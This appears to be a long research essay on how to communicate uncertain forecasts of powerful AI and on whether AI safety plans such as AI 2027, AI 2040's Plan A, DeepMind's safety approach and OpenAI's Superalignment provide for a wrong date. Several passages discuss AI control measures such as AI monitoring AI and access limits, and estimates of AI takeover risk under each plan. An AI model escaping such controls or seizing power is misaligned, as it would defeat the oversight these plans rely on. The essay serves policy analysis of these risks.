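Giving a range therefore slightly reduced trust in the number and barely affected trust in its source. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, notes in its *Paper Summary* that some loss of trust in the number is reasonable, since the range shows that it could be wrong, and concludes that forecasters can safely give numerical uncertainty to the public. In a further test on the BBC News website, readers of a live article saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, with or without "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Among the 1,531 who answered questions, those shown the range noticed the extra uncertainty but trusted the number and the statisticians as much as those who weren't.

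In the third experiment, people who read only that unemployment had fallen by between 17,000 and 215,000 trusted the figure less than people who read only the best estimate, a fall of 116,000. The difference was more than a third of a standard deviation. People who saw both the estimate and the range showed no significant drop in trust. Replacing "2030" with "some time between 2027 and 2050" in an AI plan may therefore lose trust that "2030, but perhaps as early as 2027 or as late as 2050" would keep.

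These experiments concerned present facts, which someone could in principle check. Lauren Howe and her colleagues instead tested a prediction about sea levels, with 1,174 American adults. Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019) reports that some read only that the oceans would rise about four feet in a century, while others also read that the rise could be as little as one foot or as much as seven. The second group was 7.9 percentage points more likely to have high trust in scientists. In *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive*, Howe adds that people who saw the full range considered sea-level rise a more serious problem.

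Giving the worst case without the best one did not raise trust. Many warnings about AI take this form, such as "it could come as early as 2027".

Howe's team also told half of the participants that storm surges could make the damage worse in unpredictable ways, and this erased the range's gain in trust. High trust was then 4.9 points lower than among people who had seen only the four-foot estimate, and almost 13 points lower than with the range alone. AI forecasts include many similar statements. Kokotajlo gives a one-in-five chance that the date lies outside his interval, and his group's newer forecasts assume that no government slows AI down. A forecaster can't honestly leave those out, but could follow Howe's advice and start with the uncertainty that has limits.

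All of this concerns trust, but a planner wants people to act. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) came closer to measuring action in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied…*. In 12 studies with 17,615 people, participants made a forecast, usually of a sports score, and then saw one from a statistical model or a human adviser. Most then chose which of the two forecasts would determine their bonus. For an American football game, some people saw only the model's best guess of 45 total points, while others also saw a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60. On average, people were about three percentage points more likely to follow the advice when it came with a range. This effect was small and statistically significant in only five of the ten sports studies, but it was in the same direction in 11 of the 12 studies. It didn't depend on whether the range covered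 75% or 95% of the outcomes.

### How far this carries over to AI

The ranges in these experiments were much narrower than the ones AI forecasters give. The ratio of the highest figure to the lowest is a rough way to compare them.

| Forecast or estimate | Lowest | Highest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a football game | 30 | 60 | 2 |
| Sea-level rise in a century | 1 foot | 7 feet | 7 |
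| Fall in British unemployment | 17,000 | 215,000 | 13 |
| Kokotajlo's 80% interval, August 2026 | 9 months | 14 years | 19 |
| Ord's 80% interval | 3 years | 100 years | 33 |

The ranges the researchers used were also symmetrical, with the best guess in the middle. Ord's median is about 12 years away, but his interval starts nine years before it and ends 88 years after it. A reader may think that someone whose answer runs from 2029 to the next century doesn't know anything, and it is unclear whether people would react to such an interval as they did to Howe's range or to her storm surge.

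No known experiment has given some people a single date for powerful AI and others a range, though one may exist. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to design. One group would read "2030", a second "2030, but perhaps as early as 2027 or later than 2050", a third only the range, and a fourth that nobody knows. The researchers would then ask everyone about trust and policies, as Menon and Zhang did. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three points, they would need about 4,400 people in each group, seven times as many as Menon and Zhang probably had.

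*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers regard moderately confident forecasters as more expert than highly confident ones. If officials and their advisers are more reflective than average, which nobody has shown, a range might persuade them more than it would the public.

The best evidence on the other side concerns attention. Researchers who analysed more than two million posts about scientific findings on Twitter, now X, found that people shared the more uncertain ones less often. They got the same result in an experiment with messages written by a language model. So people may trust a range as much as a date once they read it, but be less likely to come across it. This fits what Randaly conceded better than it fits any claim that people dislike ranges.

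### What a missed date costs

The title of *AI 2027* was already causing problems a year before 2027. When AI Futures Project published new forecasts around the start of 2026, several news organisations reported that it had pushed back its predicted date for the end of the world. The group responded by listing three kinds of error in the coverage.

| Outlet | Implied that the authors had been sure of 2027 | Compared the old most likely year with a newer midpoint | Took Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's view |
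|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Daily Mirror | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Washington Post | – | Yes | Yes |
| The Independent | – | Yes | Yes |
| Inc | Yes | – | – |

The last kind came from a website where readers can change the settings of the group's model. The site used Lifland's settings by default, and Lifland expected AI several years later than Kokotajlo did. The delay in the headlines was therefore partly a real revision, partly a switch from mode to median, and partly a switch from Kokotajlo's forecast to Lifland's.

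The group compiled the list itself, and the newspapers might dispute it. The group took some of the blame, admitting that it hadn't published its old medians or new mode very prominently, and changed the website to open with Kokotajlo's settings. But the original text did include caveats, and the Daily Mirror still offered to reveal "exactly how long is left".

Leaving the year out of the title *AI 2027* might not have helped. In October 2018 the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, concluded that global warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, or 12 to 34 years later, if it continued at the current rate. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces how headline writers turned the early end of that range into a deadline of 12 years to avoid catastrophe. Asayama and colleagues blamed the panel and most climate scientists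 for keeping quiet, and wanted them to challenge the deadline openly. The AI Futures Project did at least openly challenge the reading of 2027 as a deadline, although corrections rarely reach as many people as headlines.

A date can fail as a forecast or as a deadline. If a forecast event doesn't happen, people may stop believing the forecaster. Asayama and colleagues worry about this "cry-wolf" response because climate damage tends to be slow and intermittent and won't arrive all at once in 2030. If the date is a deadline for action, people may fail to act. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) discusses a 2017 Nature essay in which seven prominent figures wrote that the Paris Agreement's temperature goals would become almost unattainable if emissions rose or even stayed level after 2020. Once a deadline like that has passed, its supporters have to say that it is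 too late or name another one.

Asayama and colleagues expect politicians to prefer alternatives to rapid emissions cuts. Politicians might, for example, let temperatures exceed the limit for a while, or use solar geoengineering, which cools the planet without reducing emissions. Asayama and colleagues also argue that a tight deadline makes people neglect whatever seems less urgent, such as whether a policy is fair.

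*AI 2027* is vulnerable to both problems. The year in its title is a forecast, but many readers also took it as a deadline for governments to act.

The climate deadline also had an effect, as its critics acknowledge. Calls for radical action followed, including school strikes, Extinction Rebellion's civil disobedience and the British parliament's declaration of a climate emergency. Asayama and colleagues think the message mostly reached people who were already worried and put others off. Their paper is a commentary, though, and they did not measure these responses or the cry-wolf effect.

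Ord expects the same thing to happen with AI. He thinks most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. When 2027 passes, he warns, they may write off everyone who mentioned the year and the wider community around them. That loss of credibility would matter most if AI arrived in the mid-2030s, when people worried about its risks would need to be heard.

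A simple calculation shows how much of this damage a forecaster would deserve. Suppose a listener thinks that a forecaster and a sceptic are equally likely to understand AI. The sceptic gives a 5% chance that AI will outperform human programmers by the end of 2027. The forecaster gives a chance of p. If 2027 passes without it, the listener's trust in the forecaster should fall from 50% to

(1 − p) / ((1 − p) + 0.95)

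| Chance the forecaster gave | Trust if 2027 passes quietly | Trust if the AI arrives in time |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, the least that any author of *AI 2027* gave | 46% | 80% |
| 50%, about what Kokotajlo gave | 34% | 91% |
| 90%, what a reader of headlines might remember | 10% | 95% |

Stating a range protects trust in a forecaster only if people remember the range. A forecaster who says 50% and is remembered as having said 90% gains four points of trust if the AI arrives and loses 24 if it doesn't. The gain would also come when the AI was already here, with little time left to use the added trust, while the loss would come when the forecaster still had years of warnings to give.

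Frequent revisions may also make people trust forecasters less. Big Think reports polling by the Pew Research Center during the COVID-19 pandemic, in which a growing share of Americans said that changing guidelines had left them confused and less confident in public health officials. Officials had good reasons to change their advice as the science changed, and AI forecasters also have good reasons to change their dates. Ranges need revising too, but a modest revision leaves most of the old range in place, whereas someone who announced 2027, then 2030, then 2027 again will find it harder to explain why each date was reasonable.

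### What *AI 2027* got in return

Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027* and that it drew a lot of attention from AI researchers and the media.

Its effect is harder to judge. The same article, from July 2026, describes an administration that had only recently accepted the idea of AI safety, but it doesn't credit the scenario with the change. Kokotajlo himself didn't sound as though he had influence with the government. He defended *AI 2040* by saying that it was still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that would probably not listen.

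Nobody knows how much of the attention to *AI 2027* was due to the year. *AI 2027* also had a plot, a former OpenAI researcher as its lead author and an ending in which nearly everybody dies. One reader of Ord's essay asked why the team hadn't called it *AI 2031*. He thought that even 2030 sounds like science fiction to the public, and that a later year would have kept the scenario relevant for longer. If 2027 passed quietly, he expected people to say that "those tech-bro idiots" are always wrong.

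A co-author replied that a scenario may use any year between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of its authors' forecast, as long as they are open about it. He gave some weight to warning people that things could get crazy very soon, but said that making the story spread had not been an explicit consideration. Another commenter respected the case for a later year, but said someone could also argue that it is prudent to warn of a serious danger that might come early, even if it is less than 50% likely.

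Menon and Zhang's results suggest that the year did little to alarm the public. Officials may respond differently, because they will have to deal with a danger that arrives during their own term. A danger in 2027 would fall to Vance's administration, and one in 2031 to its successor. If the 2027 date is why the scenario got officials' attention, that date will be useless for persuading the next administration.

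### Finding words for a wide range

The same reader found Ord's distributions convincing, but said he couldn't explain one to his friends without an hour and a large napkin. When he told people that he really didn't know, but that AI could well transform the world between 2030 and 2040, most of them found this "pathetically vague and unhelpful".

Ord admitted that he didn't yet know the best answer. He liked the reader's sentence and offered an improved one, in which the leading forecasters "can't rule out" arrival before 2030 and think AI will "probably" come before 2040. This version rests on the forecasters' authority instead of the speaker's doubts, and nobody can call it wrong on 1 January 2030. But "can't rule out" understates the forecasts. Ord's essay reported Kokotajlo's, which gave a 28% chance of arrival by January 2029 and a median of 2030, so the chance of arrival before 2030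 was between 28% and 50%. Most people would use stronger words for a risk that large. "Probably" has drawbacks too, since Gaertig and Simmons' participants disliked hearing it from confident advisers, and people differ widely in how likely they think it means.

Another commenter suggested giving three numbers, the median and the dates by which arrival has a 25% and a 75% chance. American universities report applicants' test scores this way, so ordinary families already cope with it. The first reader thought three numbers would confuse over 90% of people even more than two. Howe's experiment mildly supports the suggestion. Her most successful message contained three numbers (four feet, one foot and seven feet), and a representative sample of Americans trusted it more than a message with one number. She measured trust, though, and people can trust a message without understanding it.

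The table applies the experiments' results to some ways of describing Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast. None of these wordings has been tested directly.

| Wording | What the experiments suggest |
|---|---|
| "It will come in 2030" | No clear gain in trust over a range, and it fails if 2030 passes |
| "My best guess is 2030, but it could be 2027 or after 2050" | The form that did best, though never with so wide a range |
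| "Some time between 2027 and 2050" | Less trust in one experiment, because it has no best guess |
| "It could come as early as 2027" | No gain in trust on sea levels |
| "There is about a one in four chance by the end of 2028" | People accepted numerical probabilities in sports forecasts |
| "Nobody knows" | People rate "not sure" advisers worse than confident ones |

Ord imagined explaining a broad distribution to a clever policymaker, who would reply that the forecaster had no idea when AI would come, and that it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord thought this was a pretty good summary, and much better than "four years". It may be more accurate, but it is close to the kind of admission that hurt advisers most in the experiments, and officials could use it as the excuse for delay that Ord warns about. The same forecast also gives a 28% chance before the next inauguration,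 and stating that figure is more likely to make somebody ask what will be ready by then.

Most people will see a shortened version of the full sentence, so it helps to check whether the part a headline writer would keep is true on its own. The AI Futures Project may soon have this problem again. *AI 2040* recommends a date, but anyone who remembers *AI 2027* as a prediction could easily take the new title for the latest postponement of that prediction.

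## What each plan says should happen if its date is wrong

A plan built around a date can include a *fallback provision*, which is an instruction for what to do if AI comes earlier or later. This need only take a page or two, but hardly any well-known AI plans have one for both directions, even though most of their authors are frank about how uncertain the date is.

Four questions are enough to compare the plans. Which date does the plan use, and is it a forecast, a target, a deadline or a policy choice? What changes if AI comes earlier? What changes if it comes later? Who revises the plan, and when?

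### Eight plans

Five of the plans are current. The AI Futures Project wrote two of them, *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*. The third, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues, April 2025), sets out how researchers there hope to prevent AGI from causing severe harm. The fourth is OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The fifth is Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which he followed with a second essay proposing legislation.

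The other three are older. OpenAI's Superalignment programme, announced in July 2023, was a four-year effort to learn how to control AI much smarter than people. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the programme, forecast AGI by 2027 in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) and urged the American government to prepare to take charge of it. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti, Bilge, Kasten and colleagues, proposed that all countries prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years.

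| Plan | Date and its kind | If AI comes earlier | If AI comes later | Who revises it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | 2027, forecast | No instructions | No instructions | Its authors, in separate forecasts several times a year |
| *AI 2040* | 2030, forecast; 2040, policy choice | A safety roadmap for a shorter slowdown | Very little | Its authors, who log their corrections |
| DeepMind's approach | "By 2030" is plausible | Safeguards that can go in quickly | Very little | DeepMind, on no stated schedule |
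| OpenAI's automated researcher | March 2028, target | No instructions | An admission that it may fail | OpenAI |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Acts on the pace of progress | Slow down | Less need to slow down | Amodei, once so far |
| Superalignment | July 2027, deadline | No instructions | Share the findings so that others can plan | OpenAI, which ended it in May 2024 |
| *Situational Awareness* | 2027, forecast | No instructions | Expect AGI to be a long way off | Its author, on no stated schedule |
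| *A Narrow Path* | 20 years, a duration | Depends on acting first | The 20 years may run out too soon | Institutions that it would create |

### Safeguards that can go in quickly

Shah and colleagues are highly uncertain about when powerful AI will arrive and give no best guess, but they find it plausible that it will arrive by 2030. Because there may be so little time, they want "anytime" safeguards, which a company could put in place quickly whenever it had to. They therefore concentrate on methods that fit the way companies already build AI, such as using AI systems to help people check the work of other AI systems, monitoring what a system does once people are using it, and limiting what it can access.

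This shortens the lead time, so the date matters less. In the earlier example based on METR's time horizon, a response that took 12 months needed a trigger between 10 and 51 hours. If the response took one month, the trigger would be between 132 and 151 hours on the same estimates of the pace. A planner who trusted the slowest estimate when the fastest was right would then be about two and a half weeks late, rather than seven months.

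This approach has limits. Shah and colleagues put no number on "quickly", and DeepMind hasn't shown publicly that it could introduce the whole set in a month. METR's tests can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so nobody could yet tell whether a trigger set that high had been reached. A company can switch on some protections, such as monitoring, at short notice, but it can't become secure against a foreign government's hackers that quickly, nor can governments negotiate a treaty that quickly.

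Shah and colleagues' approach has much less to offer if powerful AI comes late. They assume that today's methods of building AI will continue to lead the field. If powerful AI arrives in 2040 and works differently, safeguards that suit today's systems may not suit it. Ord's worry about researchers who only improve current methods applies here too. But Shah and colleagues state their assumptions openly, so a reader can tell when an assumption has failed.

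Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a plan for an imaginary AI company called Magma, assumes that AI will be able to automate AI research by the start of 2028, and possibly much sooner. Vastly superhuman AI might follow within another year. Anyone following the plan will know at the start of 2028 whether the assumption was right. If it was wrong, they would need a different plan, because this one depends on there being little time.

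### OpenAI's two deadlines

OpenAI has set itself two dates connected with automated research, one for safety and one for capability.

The safety date came first, in July 2023, when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced Superalignment and gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling a superintelligence. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that month. The team planned to start by building an automated researcher, roughly as good as a human, that could work on the problem.

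The announcement included a modest fallback. If the team couldn't become highly confident in its solutions, OpenAI hoped the findings would let the company and everyone else plan accordingly. OpenAI also said superintelligence could arrive within the decade, but it gave no instructions for what to do if that happened before 2027.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, ten months into the programme, and OpenAI broke up the team before anyone could use the provision. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised 20%.

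The programme therefore failed long before anyone could tell whether its date was right. People who set a deadline four years away have few reasons to act in the first year, and outsiders could not check the one promise that was measurable from the start. A yearly public statement of how much computing power the team had used would have exposed the problem sooner, with little effort.

OpenAI's capability date has lasted longer. In October 2025 Sam Altman announced goals of an AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said that "we may totally fail at this goal", and that OpenAI was publishing the goal because the public ought to know. In September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal.

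If OpenAI misses its March 2028 target, the world gets more time, so the lack of a provision for that case does little harm. It would be worse if the safety research that an automated researcher requires were late, and the company has announced no matching deadline for that research. If Superalignment had run its course, it would have finished in July 2027, leaving OpenAI only eight months to find that the safety work had failed and postpone the target.

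### Forecasts without instructions

*AI 2027* makes no recommendations, so it has no fallback if its date is wrong. The lack of recommendations was one of the main criticisms of it, according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a review in Mowshowitz's newsletter of the arguments about the two scenarios. He considered the better of its two endings more a desperate "hail mary pass" than a strategy, which its authors made succeed to show that success was possible.

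The AI Futures Project often revises the forecast in *AI 2027*, but it does so in separate publications. In December 2025, for example, it replaced the model behind the forecast, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had. The scenario still ends where it did, and readers can't tell from it which parts depend on the year.

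Aschenbrenner was more definite about what it would mean if his date was wrong. He found AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" because companies were spending far more on computing while chip designers were adapting their chips to AI and researchers were finding easy improvements to their methods. He thought much of this could happen only once. A company that has gone from spending millions on training to spending billions can't keep multiplying its budget by a thousand, because the world economy isn't big enough. He concluded that if this decade's surge doesn't produce AGI, it may be a long way off.

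Aschenbrenner's account is useful to a planner because it gives a date for changing course. It implies that somebody who reaches 2031 without AGI should start the slow projects that Ord describes, such as founding a research field. Most people whose predicted year passes without AGI instead move their prediction a year or two later and continue as before. Aschenbrenner didn't draw that conclusion himself. His recommendations, including much tighter security at the AI companies and a government project by 2027 or 2028, were all for the case in which he was right.

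### Counting from today

Two of the plans avoid the problem by not relying on a year of arrival.

Amodei's proposals are about controlling the pace of AI progress. He wanted outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry on how fast to go, and cooperation between countries. Nobody has to revise a rule about pace if the predicted date is wrong, because companies have to slow down if progress is fast and have to do little differently if it is slow.

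But a rule of this kind needs a speed limit and somebody to measure the speed. Measuring it at Anthropic took METR months and still left a wide range. Anthropic could take only the first of Amodei's three steps alone, because the other two need rivals and governments to agree. If AI research is automated in 2027, the companies could reach that point while they are still negotiating.

In *A Narrow Path*, Miotti and colleagues propose that countries prevent superintelligence for 20 years to give themselves time to build international institutions and learn how to make powerful AI safe. The plan doesn't require a forecast of when superintelligence would otherwise arrive, as long as the ban starts before then.

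A ban whose length is counted from the day of signing protects best if the danger is close, whatever date its proposers expect. A 20-year ban that began in 2027 would end in 2047. Ord's 80% interval spans a hundred years, so on his forecast there is a real chance that the ban would end before anyone could have built a superintelligence even without it. Countries would then have used up their patience on years when the ban was hardly needed.

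### The two dates in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040* uses both a forecast and a chosen date, and its authors arrived at them separately.

The forecast is that AI would fully automate AI research in 2030 if nobody intervened. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, thought when he started it that there were roughly even odds of AI moving that fast or faster (Hamamoto, 2026, *What Is AI 2040?*). Kokotajlo had thought the same about 2027, the date in the earlier scenario. The team wanted its scenarios to cover different parts of its uncertainty.

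The group hedges, in a way, by writing several single-date stories instead of one plan for many dates. This works for a reader who knows both stories, but each is complete in itself, and most people will read only one. The second story also covers fewer of the possibilities than it might seem to, since 2030 is only three years after 2027, and nobody has written a story for 2036.

Plan A, the course its authors recommend, sets 2040 as the date when America and China begin to relax their agreed cap on AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project giving his own opinion, explains why the delay lasts about a decade. A longer delay gives the treaty more time to collapse, as several arms control agreements have. It also gives a country that has hidden some of its chips more time to build a dangerous AI in secret, which the team estimates would take somewhat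 over ten years. Meanwhile, chips and methods improve until a university's computers could train an AI that needs a giant data centre today, and nobody could then verify compliance with the treaty.

Both plans allow their dates to change. Astral Codex Ten says that AI starts to become superintelligent in 2040 partly "for narrative flow". By then the risks of waiting would have shrunk, and if AI systems that people had good reason to trust said they needed until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time. In *Plan A*, AI Futures Project says that restarting AI development in January 2030 isn't essential either. If the two countries weren't confident that they could prevent the theft of AI systems, they would stay paused until they were.

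These are good provisions, but they deal with safety research that is running late. The authors offer much less for cases where a plan correctly predicts progress in safety but misjudges how fast AI will advance. AI Futures Project also concedes that the plan depends on everybody eventually agreeing about whether such theft is possible. If they never agreed, the pause would never end.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on drafts, recommended removing the dates so that people would discuss the details instead of the number 2040. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* rejects this because critics would then complain that there were no dates. The plan could have met both concerns by counting years from the treaty and naming 2029 only as an example.

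### Five responses to one year

The plot of *AI 2040* divides in 2029, when a new American president has to choose what to do about AI. Each choice has its own plan. Lifland estimated in a supplement, *Comparing Possible Plans*, how well each plan would turn out, and five of the authors gave odds that each would happen. Hamamoto sets out their figures.

| Plan | What America does | Time from automated coding to an AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding takeover | Odds that it happens |
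|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Slows down together with China, with inspections | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI and spends the lead on safety | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows down at home through regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | Leaves the leading company to slow down by itself | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Races, with at least 1% of resources on safety | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

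Lifland gave no such estimates for Plan S, an indefinite halt to the development of more capable AI. The authors think it might be better than Plan A, but expect a halt to collapse within about a decade. Lifland wrote that he was far from confident in the precise numbers, but confident that Plan A was much better than Plans B to D.

*AI 2040* covers a wide range of political possibilities, but all its plans start in the same year. Lifland's percentages assume that somebody attempts each plan from early 2029, so they don't show how valuable any plan would be in 2027 or 2036.

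Greenblatt (2025), who later became one of the authors, sorted an earlier set of plans by how much political support each one needs. Plan A takes ten years, Plan B uses one to three years that the American government secures, and Plan C uses the leading company's lead of two to nine months over its rivals. Under Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can, and under Plan E hardly anybody does anything. He estimates that the risk of AI takeover rises from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E.

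Greenblatt's version is useful to anyone unsure of the date because it matches plans to lengths of delay, such as ten years or six months, so it applies equally in 2027 and 2035. A company surprised by early AI could estimate how much delay it was likely to get and turn to the right plan. But political support takes time to build, so an early date makes the bad plans more likely, though their contents stay the same.

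### If research is automated in 2027

In November Lifland and colleagues came to expect full automation of AI research in 2027. In *AI 2040*, the comparable milestone is AI overtaking human AI researchers, which happens in mid-2030 if nobody slows down, and AI is superintelligent by early 2031. If both dates were three years earlier, AI would overtake human researchers in mid-2027 and be superintelligent by early 2028, before the president who makes the deal with China takes office in January 2029.

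The schedule as written would therefore come about a year too late, and somebody would have to begin before the plan begins.

The same steps can move with the forecast, if the intervals between them stay the same.

| Step | As written | If AI research is automated in 2027 | If in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| America and China declare their chips and pause training | 2029 | 2026 | 2035 |
| Development restarts under joint rules | 2030 | 2027 | 2036 |
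| AI reaches the level of top human experts and stops there | 2035 | 2032 | 2041 |
| People begin to hand over control to AI they trust | 2040 | 2037 | 2046 |
| The president who has to make the deal | Elected in 2028 | The current one | Elected in 2032 |

The middle column starts in a year that is almost over, so a 2027 version of Plan A would have to be cut down. Some of it could still work, because the first year of the deal is deliberately crude. Big owners of AI chips and their suppliers publish what they have bought and sold, starting with companies that bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 Nvidia H100s. Each country sends inspectors to the other's data centres, and by the end of the year each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its computing power. None of this requires a new invention, and the pause on training comes first.

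The verification technology would also be late. To let companies keep running their existing AI while nobody trains a new one, the two countries have to install devices in each other's data centres that detect training. AI Futures Project notes that some of this work is under way and more is needed, and Astral Codex Ten estimates that all the verification technology would take one to two years. A programme that started in December 2026 would finish between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028. Until then, the countries would have to either switch off many data centres or trust each other.

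Another part of the plan might no longer make sense if the pause came after AI could do AI research unaided. The authors let existing AI run during the pause because in their story it can't do that yet. More capable systems could keep looking for better methods during the pause, although they couldn't test their ideas by training large new systems, which would hold them back considerably. The countries would then need a rule about how companies use AI as well as how they train it.

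In the story, AI also advances slowly through the human range under supervision from 2030 to 2035. On the November forecast, that advance could well be over before anyone was able to supervise it. The arrangement that discourages cheating also takes years to build. China puts its new data centres in Canada and America puts its own in Mongolia, where the other country could seize them, and each would destroy its data centres rather than let that happen. In 2027 nearly all the big data centres would still be in their home countries.

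Politicians would have even less time to change their views. One reader of AI Futures Project's announcement said the group seems to assume that by 2028 political leaders will see AI as a race to superintelligence that they can't discuss without discussing China. The reader doubted this because most politicians still see AI and China as separate subjects. In the story, an election campaign about AI helps to change their minds, and there is no such campaign in 2027.

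#### America first

The authors have been adjusting the plan, though not in the story itself. In August they published proposals for regulating AI in America before any deal with China, and conceded that it may be good to start with domestic regulation. They thought this would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have less capable American AI to learn from and fewer secrets to steal.

The plan offers four options. Congress could pause improvements in AI for a time, or limit the risk that outside assessors would tolerate. It could let companies automate AI research only with older AI, such as systems that finished training at least nine months earlier. Or it could make companies devote perhaps 70% of their computing power to serving customers and 25% to safety work that outsiders can inspect, leaving 5% for everything else.

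None of the options depends on a year, and AI Futures Project's figures allow a rough test of the last one. It estimates that with a tenth of the computing power for research, the *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would take six times as long, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September that leading companies use about half of their computing power for AI research. Cutting that share to 5% would be a tenfold reduction, so a one-year takeoff, as in Plan D, would take about six years. Lifland expects a takeoff of the same length under Plan A.

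Kokotajlo asked the senators for something milder, a cut to around 10%. If the relationship is smooth, that would make the takeoff about 3.5 times slower (range about 2.4 to 4.3). So a law that Congress could pass alone might, in theory, make the takeoff last two to four years instead of one.

There are two large reservations. The estimate is the group's own best guess, and the group attributes most of the uncertainty to not knowing how fast AI software is improving now. The law would also apply only to companies under American control. A Chinese company a few months behind, as in *AI 2027*, would pass the Americans long before the extra years were up, unless the lack of American work to copy did hold it back. The authors therefore treat domestic rules as a first step. In November they asked for the same sequence at a faster pace, with an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement.

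If no agreement comes, the most useful material is a supplement on safety research. One of the authors explained in AI Futures Project's discussion thread that they had written it with Plan C in mind, "assuming much less lead time than Plan A". A company with a few months to spare would learn more from it than from the story. Lifland's 40% for Plan C would probably be too high in 2027, because he assumed that researchers would have until 2029 to prepare.

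Greenblatt thinks that Plan A holds up reasonably well even if people carry it out partly or badly, because inspections and openness about research provide much of the benefit on their own. That seems right for 2029. In 2027 it holds only for the parts of the plan that could be ready by then, and the inspectors could be ready sooner than the technology.

### If it takes until after 2035

If AI improved much more slowly and didn't automate its own research until 2036, the 2028 American election would be about something else, no president would propose a treaty in 2029, and Plan A would remain unused. Astral Codex Ten accepts that outcome, citing the economist Milton Friedman's view that real change happens in a crisis and follows whichever plans are already available. Keeping an unused plan does no harm, although its details would need regular updating as chips and methods changed.

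A false alarm would do more harm. Suppose something frightening in 2028 persuades America and China to sign the treaty eight years before AI could have automated its own research. If the work still takes ten years of supervised progress, the treaty has to last from 2029 until about 2046. As an illustration, suppose it has a 5% chance of collapsing in any year. It would then have a 57% chance of surviving the 11 years in the plan's scenario, but a 42% chance of surviving 17 years. If the countries waited until 2035 to sign, the chance would be 57% again.

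The treaty would also lose much of its public support. In the story, a slowdown is popular because the world economy grows by around 50% in 2032 and the American government pays every adult $45,000 that year from fees on chips and robots. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whose criticism Hamamoto reports, doubted that any realistic scenario had such growth, even with very capable AI. If AI were merely useful, people would be asked to accept restrictions and inspectors while getting only ordinary growth.

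Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, raised a more worrying possibility, which he calls "dry tinder". Under Plan A, countries keep building data centres while they hold back research, and by 2034 the world has computing power equivalent to 60 billion H100 chips. If the treaty then broke down, the countries would have far more computing power to race with than if they had never signed. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a reply on LessWrong, quotes a possible case in which computing power would have been too scarce for an intelligence explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%. The plan itself could then create the explosion it was meant to prevent.

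According to the reply, the speed of an explosion is probably not a major cause of risk, and how much researchers have learned by then about controlling AI is likely to matter more. Researchers would learn a good deal about this during a slow decade under Plan A. But Davidson's point holds for anyone who thinks speed matters, and it is strongest if AI was going to come late.

AI Futures Project would like somebody to write a version of Plan A that limits the number of chips and leaves research methods largely alone. One commenter on the group's announcement thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, and a Plan A author agreed that it was among about five plans that could compete with Plan A. Another commenter wanted to go further and destroy the factories that make the chips, arguing that rebuilding them would take 10 to 20 years. The author objected that a secret project with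 100,000 chips would gain little under Plan A but might gain a great deal in a world with few other chips.

If AI arrives late, a limit on chips looks like the better choice and publishing research looks like the worse one. With a limit, nobody has a stockpile if the treaty fails, and countries can raise the limit if AI turns out to be slow. Plan A makes almost all AI research public so that everyone can check it. A commenter on AI Futures Project's post wrote that plans should be easy to amend and that nobody can take back a published method. Plan A lists reversible progress among its four principles, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall an algorithm. Its principle of openness about research is hard to reconcile with reversibility if AI is still many years away.

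Astral Codex Ten dismisses the late case quickly, saying that if AI produces only a few useful innovations in the 2040s, its author was wrong about everything and none of it matters. That is fair if transformative AI never comes, but it skips the cases in between. An AI that automates research in 2036 would be just as dangerous as one that does so in 2030, and by then the treaty might have weakened. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten similarly wrote that he would have felt better about Plan A if it had discussed in more depth a world where AI's self-improvement stalls or slows down, though he expected that the plan could adapt.

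### What would be worth doing in any year

When the date is in doubt, few of the plans are entirely good or bad, because each one includes some measures that would help in any year and others that are right only at a particular time.

In September the AI Futures Project reduced Plan A to a single page for policymakers. The page says governments should now make AI companies more open, hire more people who understand AI, track where the chips are, enforce the existing limits on chip exports, and fund research on inspecting data centres.

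The first two would be useful whether AI research is automated in 2027 or 2040, and would do some good even if it never is. Research on inspections is nearly as safe. It costs little compared with a data centre, takes one to two years, and comes before any treaty, so a planner would regret postponing it. If AI comes late, some of the devices will be out of date, but the people who built them will know how to build replacements.

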